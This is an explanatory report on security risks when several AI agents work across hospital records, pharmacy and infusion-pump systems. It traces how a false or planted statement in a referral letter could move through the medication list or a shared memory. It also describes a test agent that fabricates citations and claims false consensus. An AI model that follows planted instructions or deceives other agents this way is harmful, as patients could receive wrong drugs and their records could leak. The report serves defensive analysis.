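# Security risks of multiple AI agents working across hospital records, pharmacy and device systems

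## How AI agents connect to hospital records, pharmacies and devices

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps and acts through software tools. Hospitals have begun to connect agents to the electronic health record (EHR), their main system for notes, results and orders, and to the software that handles medicines. Researchers have also built prototypes that read data from medical devices. Several agents that pass messages, share data or act on each other's output form a multi-agent system. The security risk specific to such a system is that one agent can pass false information to another, which then acts on it. For example, one agent might enter a false statement from a letter in the record, and a second agent might order a drug based on that entry. The second agent cannot easily detect that the statement is false, or tell whether it came from an honest mistake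 or an attacker.

### One drug from order to pump

For example, a patient with a blood clot in the lung may need heparin, a drug that slows clotting. Nurses give it as a continuous infusion into a vein. Too little can let the clot grow and too much can cause bleeding, so hospital staff check the drug several times before it reaches the patient. Details vary between hospitals, but the usual steps are as follows.

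The doctor enters the order in the EHR. The software compares it with the patient's recorded allergies, weight and current drugs and shows a warning if it finds a conflict. The doctor can override the warning, and the order takes effect when the doctor signs it. It then appears in a queue in the pharmacy system, which in many hospitals is part of the same EHR. A pharmacist checks the order against the patient's laboratory results and other medicines, then verifies it or calls the doctor. The pharmacist looks, for example, for a second anticoagulant such as apixaban, a tablet that many patients take at home, because taking two anticoagulants together raises the risk of bleeding.

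After verification, the pharmacy sends a bag of heparin to the ward, or a computer-controlled cabinet on the ward unlocks a drawer for the nurse. Pharmacy staff check the product when they fill the order or stock the cabinet, usually by scanning its barcode. At the bedside, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the bag, and the electronic administration record compares both with the order. The nurse then programs the infusion pump. If the hospital has linked its pumps to the EHR, the drug and rate are filled in from the order, and the nurse confirms them before starting the infusion. Many hospitals ask a second nurse to check a heparin pump independently, and the pump has its own dose limits.

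That makes at least four people, but their checks are not fully independent, because the automatic warning and the pharmacist's review both depend on the medication list in the EHR. If apixaban is missing from that list, the software gives no warning and the pharmacist sees nothing to question, unless somebody asks the patient.

### Agents, tool calls and permissions

A language model alone only produces text. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the loop that turns it into an agent. The agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant memory and proposes an action. Software then checks the proposal and carries it out, and the result updates both the outside system and the agent's memory before the next round. The action is usually a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. The model writes the request, but an ordinary program executes it, so a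 hospital can enforce limits in that program even if the model has been misled.

In health care, an agent's request often follows FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the common standard for reading and writing health records. FHIR divides a record into typed resources, such as Observation for a laboratory result or MedicationRequest for a drug order. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) provides a test environment in which agents work on de-identified Stanford patient records through 14 FHIR tools. The agent uses GET requests to read the patient's weight, blood counts, notes and current drugs, which the server returns as structured text. To order a drug, the agent sends a POST request containing a new MedicationRequest with the drug, dose and frequency, and the server adds it to the record. FHIR lets a MedicationRequest have the status "draft" or "active",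 and the safety of an ordering agent depends largely on which of the two it may create.

The agent in this arrangement receives only the parts of the record that its own queries return, much as a doctor sees only the tabs they open. If a search misses the note about apixaban, the agent will not have that information.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a more general, common interface through which agents find and use data and tools. A hospital can put an MCP server in front of a FHIR server so that any compatible agent can find out which requests it may make. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical agents, places FHIR in the data layer and MCP in a newer layer for agent communication, along with the protocols agents use to delegate work to one another. MCP adds no capabilities of its own. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent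 connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) quotes the interoperability specialist Brendan Keeler, who told a conference session that "MCP is just an API", limited to the functions the EHR exposes. Keeler added that software that operates the screens as a person would can sometimes reach more of a workflow. Such an agent can do whatever the logged-in user can do, which is convenient for developers but makes the agent hard to restrict.

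Every one of these routes needs a login. A service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person, with its own key and permissions. An agent that runs under one can do whatever the account permits, for every patient the account covers, no matter who asked. Alternatively, an agent can use one person's permissions. Emmie, the patient-facing assistant from the EHR company Epic, can reach only what the patient can already see in the patient portal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Community Health Network launches Epic’s Emmie in MyChart*. TechTarget's *Athenahealth, Claude team up to let patients query their EHR data* describes a similar arrangement over MCP, in which patients sign in with their own credentials, choose which information the model may read and can withdraw access later. An attacker who misleads an agent limited to one patient's permissions can reach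 only that patient's chart, while misleading an agent with a broad service account could expose the records of a whole ward.

The attacker would expose protected health information (PHI), the term in the US privacy law HIPAA for identifiable health information that a provider, an insurer or one of their contractors holds or transmits. A patient's name beside the word "heparin" is PHI, and it remains PHI in an agent's prompt, a message between agents or an agent's memory.

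### How agents hand work on

Agents communicate most visibly through direct messages, in which one agent sends another a request or a result. They can also share a memory that each of them reads and writes. *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems* (Dhar, Singh and Manikonda, 2026) mentions both patterns in its review of multi-agent designs.

The patient's record is a third channel between agents, and it is more developed in hospitals than similar channels are in most other workplaces. One agent writes a note or changes the medication list, and another reads it an hour later. Neither agent needs any information about the other. Two companies' products can therefore form a multi-agent system that nobody designed, and a diagram of the messages between agents would not show the link. A single product can also reuse its own output. The inpatient note generator from Oracle, another large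 EHR vendor, draws on prior days' notes to draft today's progress note, so a mistake in a note that a doctor signs on Monday becomes part of the source material for Tuesday's draft.

Agents may also store information on their own in one session and retrieve it in later ones, such as a doctor's preferred starting dose. A false entry in this persistent memory can influence decisions long after the conversation that produced it. Unlike the orders and notes that doctors sign, a memory entry usually has no signature and does not appear in the chart, where a clinician would see it.

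Any of these channels can carry a prompt injection, which is text an attacker places in a model's input to change what the model does. This works because the model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. An attacker doesn't need an EHR login if an agent reads outside documents, such as referral letters or patient messages.

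### What hospitals use in late 2026

Most AI tools released by EHR vendors prepare drafts for a person to confirm. Zhu and colleagues sort medical agents into three levels of autonomy. At the first level, the agent makes suggestions and the clinician makes every decision. At the second, the agent breaks a task into steps and calls tools by itself, but a clinician reviews the result before anything happens to the patient. At the third, the agent runs a whole workflow and calls a human only for exceptions. They found no system that fully reaches the third level, and they found that commercial products were concentrated in documentation and triage, where the benefit is immediate and the liability is limited.

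Epic holds 43.7% of the US market for acute-care records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), so its choices influence many hospitals. Its assistant for clinicians, Art, listens to a visit, drafts the note and queues up orders. When the charting tool went live in February, an Epic vice president described it as "more of a passive scribe", according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026). By August, clinicians in more than 70 specialties were using the charting tool, and over 300 health systems used Art's record summaries.

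In February, Oracle (2026) announced that its Clinical AI Agent would listen to appointments and draft orders, including new and refilled prescriptions. The drafts go to a physician for review and approval, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*. In September, the company extended the product to inpatient nurses for voice charting and patient summaries, according to TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses*.

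These accounts come from the vendors or from trade reporters who attended their presentations. They are decent evidence of which functions exist and roughly how many sites have switched them on, but poor evidence of how carefully a tired doctor reads a draft after reviewing many others that day. The human check depends on that careful reading.

Some functions already go further than drafting. In TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, Jackie Gerhart, Epic's chief medical officer, described a tool that reads chest X-ray reports. When a report recommends follow-up for an incidental finding, the tool adds the finding to the patient's record and schedules the appointment. Gerhart mentioned no clinician who confirms either step, though there may be one. Patients at Ochsner Health in Louisiana have rescheduled more than 14,900 appointments through Emmie. The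 vendors seem to be granting autonomy roughly in order of how easily a mistake can be undone, and a wrong appointment is much easier to undo than a wrong infusion.

Agents that pass information to one another are also in live use, on a small scale. In Epic's Ergo Visit, Emmie talks with the patient before an appointment, and then Emmie and Art prepare a list of topics for the physician. Text that a patient types at home therefore reaches Art, the assistant that works for the physician. As of August, Ergo Visit was live at Ochsner and with five physicians in an Epic collaborative. Oracle (2026) also says in a press release that its agents "work together as a system" and share context across workflows, but a press release is weak evidence of what information they exchange.

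Connections to outside software are newer still. Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, reported in October that Epic's agents can now read information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. Agents that hospitals build in Agent Factory, Epic's no-code platform, can use the same feature. Early adopters have Agent Factory now, and Epic expects to make it widely available in 2027. Deans reported in November that Epic also plans to let outside agents connect to its software over MCP in 2027, but the company did not say in which month or which clinical functions it would open to them. The choice of functions matters more than the month, because an outside agent that can only read a medication list poses a privacy risk, while one that can write to the list can affect treatment.

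Evidence is sparser further along the pathway. *MUSC Health Expands Epic-Integrated AI Agent “Emily” to Retail and Specialty Pharmacy* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the Medical University of South Carolina has extended a voice agent linked to Epic into its retail and specialty pharmacies. This is a different setting from the queue where a hospital pharmacist verifies an infusion. None of the Epic or Oracle functions described here verifies an inpatient order in the pharmacist's place or sets a pump. Epic is exploring agents for routine visits, according to Diaz (2026) in *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*.

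Estimates of overall adoption conflict less than they appear to. More than 85% of Epic's customers use its AI, but that figure includes customers that have switched on only one feature. Dhar and colleagues write that most hospital AI projects remain fragmented pilots, but they work for a company with its own hospital platform to promote, so their claim deserves less weight.

Agents often fail even without an attacker, which is another reason to keep a clinician in the loop. Liu and colleagues gave 12 models 100 tasks adapted from real specialist consultations, with an average of 27 tool calls per task. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt, but only 28% when it had to succeed in three separate runs. The models made errors in finding data, reasoning and placing orders, so there was no single weak point to fix. These scores are for models from spring 2026,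 and the benchmark tested one agent working without an attacker or anything to check its work.

### Four invented agents

The following example is invented, and no hospital is known to run such a system. It puts one agent at each stage of the heparin pathway so that readers can follow a fault from one agent to the next.

| Agent | May read | May write | Who confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Referral letters, current medication list | Medication list, intake summary | Nobody beforehand; a nurse reviews the list later |
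| Ordering agent | Medication list, notes, allergies, laboratory results | Draft orders | The doctor signs |
| Pharmacy agent | Signed orders, medication list, allergies, laboratory results | Check result and a place in the verification queue | The pharmacist verifies |
| Device agent | Pump and monitor readings, active orders | Proposed pump settings | The nurse sets the pump |

Each agent runs under its own service account. The intake agent passes its work to the ordering agent through the medication list in the record, which the ordering agent reads as is. After the doctor signs the order, the ordering agent sends the reason for it directly to the pharmacy agent. All four agents read from and write to one shared persistent memory.

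In the best case, the referral letter mentions apixaban and the intake agent adds it to the medication list. The ordering agent finds it there and drafts the heparin order with a note on when the patient last took apixaban. The doctor signs the order, the pharmacy agent marks the timing as acceptable and queues it, and the pharmacist agrees. Once the infusion is running, the device agent compares the pump's rate with the order. If the order calls for a change, the agent proposes one, and the nurse accepts or ignores it.

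Oracle's product includes a close counterpart to the ordering agent. The intake agent's direct entry resembles that of Epic's X-ray tool, but errors in a medication list are more dangerous. The pharmacy and device agents are less like any product on sale. The intake agent is the only one that reads letters from strangers and the only one that can change the record without prior approval.

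## What threat analysis and simple models predict

Before anyone tests a multi-agent system, researchers can use probability theory to work out how errors accumulate as agents pass work along, and a map of permissions to trace where planted text could travel. Neither method can show how often either problem would affect a hospital.

### Errors in a chain and errors in a vote

Suppose n agents handle a case one after another, and each has probability e of adding an error that nobody catches. If the errors are independent, all n agents get the case right with probability (1 − e)^n, so the chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. With three agents and an error rate of 5%, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. A fourth agent raises it to 18.5%. The 5% and the percentages in the three-agent vote below are illustrations, not hospital measurements.

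The true figure would be lower if staff caught some errors or if some errors made no difference to the patient. The formula also doesn't justify giving all the work to one agent, because a single agent may make more mistakes per step as the text it has to keep track of gets longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) weighs this problem against the information agents lose when they summarize a case for the next agent. The paper tested one model on reconciling a ledger, and a chain of agents that each handled five steps did better than a single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps. A patient record is messier than a ledger, but the result suggests that splitting up a task can sometimes prevent more errors than it adds.

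Three agents could instead separately answer the same question, such as whether it is safe to start heparin, and take a majority vote. The vote fails if at least two are wrong, which has probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or 0.7% at the same 5% error rate.

Voting only works if the agents make mistakes independently. Suppose that in 3% of cases a false entry in the medication list misleads all three agents. The vote then fails in those 3% of cases and in 0.7% of the remaining 97%, for a total of about 3.7%. Using nine agents would almost eliminate the failures caused by independent mistakes, but the vote would still fail in 3.0% of cases because all nine read the same list.

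Krishnamaneni (2026) calculated a harsher example in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, using nine simulated voters that are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. That rises to 11.57% overall if a shared failure raises every voter's error rate to 80% in a tenth of cases.

In the same example, even unanimous verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, and this rises to 24% if the shared failure gives each voter a 90% chance of being wrong. In the 90% example, a pharmacist who reviewed only close votes would catch fewer errors than one who reviewed the same number of cases at random, leaving 9.98% of verdicts wrong instead of 9.41%. Krishnamaneni recommends recording which sources the agents share, since that can explain why several of them made the same mistake.

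Real models tend to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate across models, and more strongly among accurate models and models from the same developer. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested a vote of three models that were each right about 82% of the time. The vote would have been about 91% accurate if their errors were independent, but it reached only 82.93%, typically because the evidence the models retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Neither voting test involved medical questions, but hospital agents that rely on one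 medication list would have the same problem if that list were misleading.

An agent that checks another agent's work has this weakness too. Anchan and Sen multiply the share of errors a checker would normally catch by the probability that the checker is not affected by the cause of the error. For example, a pharmacy agent might catch 80% of an ordering agent's errors when its own information is sound. If half of the ordering agent's errors come from a medication list that both agents read, the pharmacy agent would catch only 40%. Anchan and Sen assume this relationship and did not test it on real checkers.

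### Following a letter through the permissions

The calculations above treat errors as random, but an attacker can choose where to put one. A permission graph helps find the places that matter. Each agent, record and queue is a point in the graph, and an arrow runs from one point to another if information can flow that way. An agent that may read referral letters and write to the medication list creates a route from the letters to the list.

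Suppose a referral letter falsely says that a patient stopped taking apixaban a month ago, and every agent in the invented four-agent system does its job correctly. The intake agent removes the drug from the medication list without anyone confirming the change first. When a doctor signs an order for heparin, the pharmacy agent compares it with the list, finds no second anticoagulant and puts the order in the pharmacist's verification queue with a clean check result.

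The same letter can affect the proposed pump settings by two routes. The ordering agent may draft a heparin order that doesn't account for apixaban, and once the doctor signs it, the device agent proposes matching settings. The shorter route is through the shared memory. If the intake agent stores a false statement about the patient's heparin rate there, the device agent can retrieve it and propose that rate without a doctor signing an order for it.

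| Route from the letter | Who confirms before the last step | What cuts the route |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent, medication list, pharmacy agent, verification queue | The doctor signs the order, but nobody confirms the list | A nurse confirms each list entry before other agents can read it |
| Intake agent, medication list, ordering agent, signed order, device agent, proposed pump setting | The doctor signs the order | The same confirmation by a nurse |
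| Intake agent, shared memory, pharmacy or device agent, check result or proposed pump setting | Nobody | The intake agent loses permission to write to the shared memory |

Only the intake agent reads letters, so the hospital can close all these routes by controlling that agent's output. If the hospital files the intake summary among the notes, which the ordering agent reads, the nurse would also have to confirm the summary. If the hospital removed the memory permission and a nurse confirmed everything else the intake agent sent out, no text from the letter could reach another agent unreviewed. The pharmacy agent would need a similar check if the hospital later let it read emails from outside pharmacies.

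The pharmacist and the nurse at the pump still make the final decisions, but they act late in the process and may rely on the same false list. The nurse who confirms the intake agent's entries also needs a source other than the letter, because comparing the entry with the letter would show only that the agent had copied it correctly. Asking the patient, or checking when a pharmacy last dispensed apixaban, could reveal that the letter was wrong.

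The graph shows which routes exist, but not how often text gets through them. A false statement can travel an entire route while every agent works as intended. A planted instruction succeeds only if a model follows it instead of its real instructions, and experiments with planted text measure how often that happens.

### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

The sender of the letter has no permission to change the medication list, but the intake agent does. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program like this, which uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

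The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users of its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing information.

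Hardy argues that the compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct when programmers wrote it. It became unsafe when the company gave the compiler extra permission, because the compiler then had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. His remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes the program to use it. The user would supply a capability for the debugging file, so the compiler could not write to the billing file on the user's behalf.

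A hospital could apply the same idea by giving the intake agent access to one patient's medication list for one task. A planted instruction could then no longer make the agent alter another patient's record. The restriction would not stop a false statement about apixaban, because the agent has permission to update that patient's list. A language model is also easier to confuse than the compiler was, because any sentence in a letter might influence the model, whereas the compiler's user had to put the file name in a particular field.

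Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) that an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can place an instruction in the content, and the agent may then fetch the private data and send it out. The external channel can be as simple as loading an image from a web address that contains the stolen data. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this attack, and vendors have usually responded to reported cases by closing the external channel.

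Willison distrusts products advertised as detecting 95% of prompt injection attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until one version gets through. This gives a hospital good reason to remove an agent's permission rather than filter the text the agent reads, at least where the hospital can do without that permission.

In a multi-agent system, the three ingredients can be spread across several agents. None of the four invented agents can contact the outside world, but suppose the hospital let the pharmacy agent message community pharmacies. An instruction planted in a letter could then pass from the intake agent through the shared memory to the pharmacy agent, which could send out patient data. A review of each agent on its own could miss this, because neither agent would both read letters and send messages outside the hospital.

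An attacker could still corrupt the heparin order if every external channel were closed. The attack requires only untrusted content and an agent that can write something other people or agents rely on. A hospital that used the trifecta as its only test could therefore approve the four-agent system without changes.

### The fracture example and the evidence from Moltbook

*Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care* (Athni, 2026), a commentary in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, applies similar reasoning to a hypothetical trauma center. Agent A classifies long-bone fractures on X-rays and passes its result to Agent B, which decides which patients get a room first, and to Agent C, which helps with triage and resource allocation. If Agent A labels a complex fracture as simple, both of the other agents may act on the wrong label.

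Athni argues that the agents would reinforce each other's decisions and that later errors could magnify earlier ones. The example shows only that one wrong label from Agent A affects two decisions. The label itself would become more wrong only if there were feedback, such as Agent A treating a low room priority as evidence that the fracture was simple. The more immediate danger is that staff mistake agreement between Agents B and C for two independent opinions. The commentary proposes that the on-call radiologist review Agent A's classification, which is a sensible place for a check because both other agents depend on it.

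The commentary's evidence that agents amplify errors comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. According to Athni, agents there blindly repeated misleading statements from earlier posts. The commentary acknowledges that humans prompted many of the most sensational discussions but still treats the site as a proof of concept for hospitals.

Other research on the site makes that hard to accept. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate which agents were autonomous. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, so an agent that posts on a steady schedule is probably running by itself, while irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting it. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. None of the six viral phenomena Li traced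 began with a clearly autonomous agent. The percentages are rough because timing is an indirect sign and technical problems can also make posting irregular.

Errors also had little opportunity to build up in long conversations, since 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes a message on Moltbook that asked agents to post in one forum, copy the invitation into their posts and save the rule in memory. Seven synchronized accounts produced most of the resulting posts. Some other agents complied, but they stopped when the seven accounts stopped, and there was no sign that the message spread further from agent to agent.

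This weakens the commentary's argument but doesn't show that hospitals are safe. An agent on Moltbook could ignore almost anything it read, whereas a pharmacy agent has to read every signed order. Experiments that make one member of a team of agents wrong or malicious are a much better test of how errors spread.

Moltbook is better evidence that people will try to plant instructions where agents can read them. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people had bypassed the site's agent verification to run spam and prompt injection campaigns. The Simula Research Laboratory, cited by Li, found injection attempts in 2.6% of the site's content. Anyone could easily post there, so the rate in referral letters is probably far lower.

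### Scoring attack paths

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) offer a more systematic analysis in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*. They model a health-care assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. The system consists of a web application, a platform that holds the EHR data, a language model, outside tools such as translators, and an orchestrator, which is an agent that plans tasks and calls the other parts. The attacker aims to interfere with medical procedures, leak EHR data, or stop people from reaching the records and the assistant.

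For each goal, they draw a tree of the steps that could lead to it and attach possible defenses to those steps. They score how easy each step is with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard method for rating software flaws. The score depends on whether the attacker can work over a network, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something. They take most of the scores from published flaws that resemble the step. The tree uses the score of the easiest step where an attacker has several options, and the score of the hardest where the attacker must complete several steps.

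In the prompt injection path, the attacker must first control what reaches the model, most easily by taking over a user's computer, which scores 3.89. Delivering the malicious prompt also scores 3.89, so the whole path does too. Adding 3.60 for the harm from altered medical advice and rounding up gives 7.5 out of 10, which counts as high.

Nagaraja and Bahsi then recalculate the score with different defenses. Tying each session to a known device lowers it to 6.5. Cleaning up the input and separating instructions from data lowers it to 5.9, and protecting every way into the prompt channel lowers it to 5.3. Adding human approval for high-impact actions to that protection leaves the score at 5.3, although they rate this step as one of the most expensive controls.

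That last result follows from the scoring rule and is weak evidence against human approval. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting past each of two independent barriers. The chance of getting past both is 9%, but under a rule that counts only the hardest step, the second barrier doesn't change the score. The researchers still recommend human approval as a last safeguard for high-impact actions.

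Their prompt injection path also fits the referral letter poorly. All five ways into the prompt channel involve a user, a user's device, an access key or a network connection. The sender of a letter needs none of these, because the hospital gives the letter to the intake agent. Protecting all five would lower the score without preventing prompt injection through a letter.

Another path in the same tree is closer to the four-agent system. It covers attacks on the orchestrator, including false entries in shared memory and impostor agents, and it also starts at 7.5. It falls to 5.3 with the combined use of a list of permitted tasks, a fixed task order, integrity checks when agents hand over work, and digital signatures on their responses. These controls would stop an outsider from posing as the intake agent, but not the real intake agent from passing on a false statement under a valid signature.

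The scores are too coarse to rank the threats, since 13 of the 15 attack branches in the study score 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that the scores repeat because they assumed similar conditions for most attacks and gave each goal a single kind of harm. They consider the change in score after adding a defense more useful than the score itself.

A companion paper, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), separates the medical risks more clearly by rating each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two ratings. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scores 20, corrupted medication advice 16, unauthorized procedures 12 and mixing information between patients 9. The researchers based these ratings on their own judgment and planned to have clinicians and security practitioners check them.

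A likelihood of 4 in this scoring system means that attackers know a suitable technique and moderate protections exist. It can't be converted into a number of attacks per year. Neither Nagaraja and Bahsi nor Athni measured how often anyone attacks a hospital's agents or how often such an attack would harm a patient.

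## Experiments in which one agent is wrong or malicious

To measure how often one agent accepts another's error, researchers can make one agent malicious or put a false statement into one message, then compare the results with those of an undisturbed run. Because the other agents still have unaltered information that could reveal the fault, they are more likely to notice it than four hospital agents that all read the same false medication list.

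### One malicious agent among five

*MedSentry* (Chen, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much damage a malicious agent does in five-agent teams under four topologies, or patterns of who can send messages to whom. In the shared pool, all five agents wrote to one discussion that everyone could read. In the centralized design, they reported to a leader, who gave the verdict. In the layered design, each level passed its work to the next, and the last agent summarized it. In the decentralized design, the agents exchanged messages with one another without a leader. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, which is well behind today's models, so the scores are early results.

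The teams answered 5,000 adversarial prompts (requests designed to draw out harmful answers) on subjects such as medication misuse and medical fraud. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts, physicians selected the most relevant ones, and the two models reworded those to hide the bad intent. For the attack, the researchers replaced one randomly chosen agent with a malicious one, which invented citations, fabricated evidence and falsely claimed professional agreement.

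Another model scored the replies from 0 to 90 against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics, with higher scores for safer replies. It scored the first 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and the full reply separately. The table shows the average of the two scores.

| Topology | No malicious agent | One malicious agent | Malicious agent, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 82.3 | 80.2 | 81.6 |
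| Layered | 78.1 | 75.0 | 76.1 |
| Centralized | 75.9 | 72.2 | 74.8 |
| Shared pool | 76.0 | 69.1 | 74.2 |

The paper lists the shared pool's score with the defense as 76.0, but 76.0 is the pool's starting score, and the percentages beside it imply 74.2. The centralized score under attack may be about half a point too high, because the paper's average for full replies doesn't match the two results it was calculated from.

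The shared-pool design lost 6.9 points, more than three times the decentralized design's loss. Chen and colleagues attribute this to open sharing. Whatever the malicious agent writes in the pool reaches all four other agents and stays there for them to use in their replies. They attribute the decentralized design's resilience to redundancy and isolation, since honest agents can still reach one another by routes that avoid the malicious one.

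That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately from other differences between the designs. The scoring also varied. In the shared pool and the decentralized design, the grader read the whole discussion, including the malicious agent's own messages, so the score could fall even if no other agent believed them. In the other two designs, the grader read only the final summary or the leader's verdict. Scores for the shared pool and the decentralized design are therefore fairly comparable with each other, but less so with scores for the other two.

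The ranking also depends on how long the agents talk. The scores above come from a single round. The centralized team did worst in the longest discussions, perhaps because the malicious agent had several chances to persuade the one agent whose verdict counted. Its score for full replies had fallen by 18.7% after three rounds, compared with a reported 3.6% after one. The shared pool's score for the first 100 tokens fell most in the second round, by 13.8%, and recovered slightly in the third. The decentralized team's losses stayed at 2% to 3%.

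Adding honest agents helped too. The shared pool's score for the first 100 tokens fell by 13.2% with three agents and by 8.8% with six. This is unsurprising, since one malicious agent makes up a third of the smaller team and a sixth of the larger one.

In the invented four-agent hospital system, the shared memory most resembles the pool, so the MedSentry result is a modest reason to give the agents separate memories. It is weaker evidence about the medication list, because the agents use the list as a record of facts rather than a place to argue.

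The defense in the table's last column is an extra agent that screens the others. It first scores each agent on a ten-item questionnaire adapted from psychological scales for traits such as psychopathy and manipulativeness. An agent that scores above 60 goes on a watch list. If it then fabricates data, pressures the others or breaks ethical rules, the screening agent isolates it. In the shared pool, the screening agent removes the isolated agent's permission to write and deletes everything it has contributed. In the centralized design, the leader stops receiving the isolated agent's messages.

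This recovered about three quarters of the loss in the shared pool but only about a third in the layered design. The questionnaire suited this attacker, whose instructions gave it a malicious personality, but it would be much less useful against an intake agent that had no such instructions and copied a false statement from a letter. Deleting the agent's earlier contributions would be more useful to a hospital, but it would work only if staff could find every record entry the agent had written and every later decision that relied on one.

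### A wrong suggestion during a diagnosis

In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) measured diagnostic accuracy in simulated consultations. They used 214 cases from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and ran every agent on GPT-4.1. A doctor agent questioned a patient agent for ten turns and could then consult a specialist agent for up to five more. A fourth agent supplied test results. A fifth inserted suggestions that stood in for human advice, such as telling the doctor agent to consider diabetes in a patient with a rectal mass. The patient's symptoms and test results stayed correct throughout.

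To find the sensitive moments, the researchers first ran all 214 cases without any suggestions. The doctor agent gave its best diagnosis after every turn, and a program measured how much each diagnosis differed in meaning from the previous one. The researchers called the 10% of turns with the largest changes "fault points". Many fell at turns 2 and 3, when the doctor had just begun questioning the patient, and at turn 11, the first exchange with the specialist.

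A fault point is therefore a moment when the diagnosis was already changing. The experiments varied the content and number of the suggestions but placed them at fault points, so they don't show that the same bad advice would do less harm at turn 7.

In the main comparison, the doctor agent was right in 50% of cases without a suggestion. A wrong suggestion lowered this to 48%, with or without supporting reasons. A correct one raised it to 56%, or 60% with reasons. Liu, Mehta and colleagues conclude that the system is as sensitive to misleading advice as to helpful advice, but the two-point loss is much smaller than the gains of six and ten points. In a related test on 50 cases, they presented wrong suggestions with nine kinds of biased reasoning. Accuracy ranged from 44% to 52%, which is within three cases of the 50% scored without a suggestion.

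The effect looks larger in 25 cases that had fault points in both parts of the consultation. Without suggestions, the doctor agent got 60% of them right. A wrong suggestion during the conversation with the patient lowered this to 32%, or seven fewer correct diagnoses. A wrong suggestion during the specialist consultation lowered it to 40%, or to 48% if the suggestion came with reasons. The paper describes the specialist stage as more fragile, but in these cases accuracy fell further at the patient stage. An early suggestion may do more damage because it can change which questions the doctor agent asks and which tests it orders.

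Repeating a wrong suggestion had an uncertain effect. Accuracy fell from 44.4% with one suggestion to 36% with three, but when the suggestions included reasons, it stayed between 32% and 36%. The same table lists an accuracy of 19% without wrong suggestions, which would mean that bad advice improved the diagnoses. That figure seems to come from a different set of cases. The paper's claim that correct advice raised accuracy by up to 40% appears to depend on it, so it is unreliable too.

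The conversations show that an agent can recover from bad advice. In one, the inserted message suggested viral encephalitis, an infection of the brain, for a confused patient with a fever and stiff muscles. The doctor agent took the idea seriously, but it also noticed that the patient had long taken haloperidol, an antipsychotic. That drug history led it to the correct diagnosis, neuroleptic malignant syndrome, which is a dangerous reaction to such drugs.

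Wrong suggestions also led the doctor agent to request more tests and to disagree more often with the specialist. A hospital might watch for those signs, although difficult cases would presumably produce them too. Correct suggestions sometimes led the doctor agent to settle on a diagnosis early, without consulting the specialist.

### How often later agents correct a mistake

One recovered diagnosis doesn't show how often agents recover from errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tracked individual statements as each agent passed its answer to the next. They ran 250 two-agent and 250 three-agent chains using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. The questions covered ten general subjects, including vaccines, DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own answer.

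The researchers split each answer into single factual claims, compared each claim with a set of reference facts, and asked a model to judge it. They combined the results into a score from 0 to 1 for hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or unsupported. The average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains.

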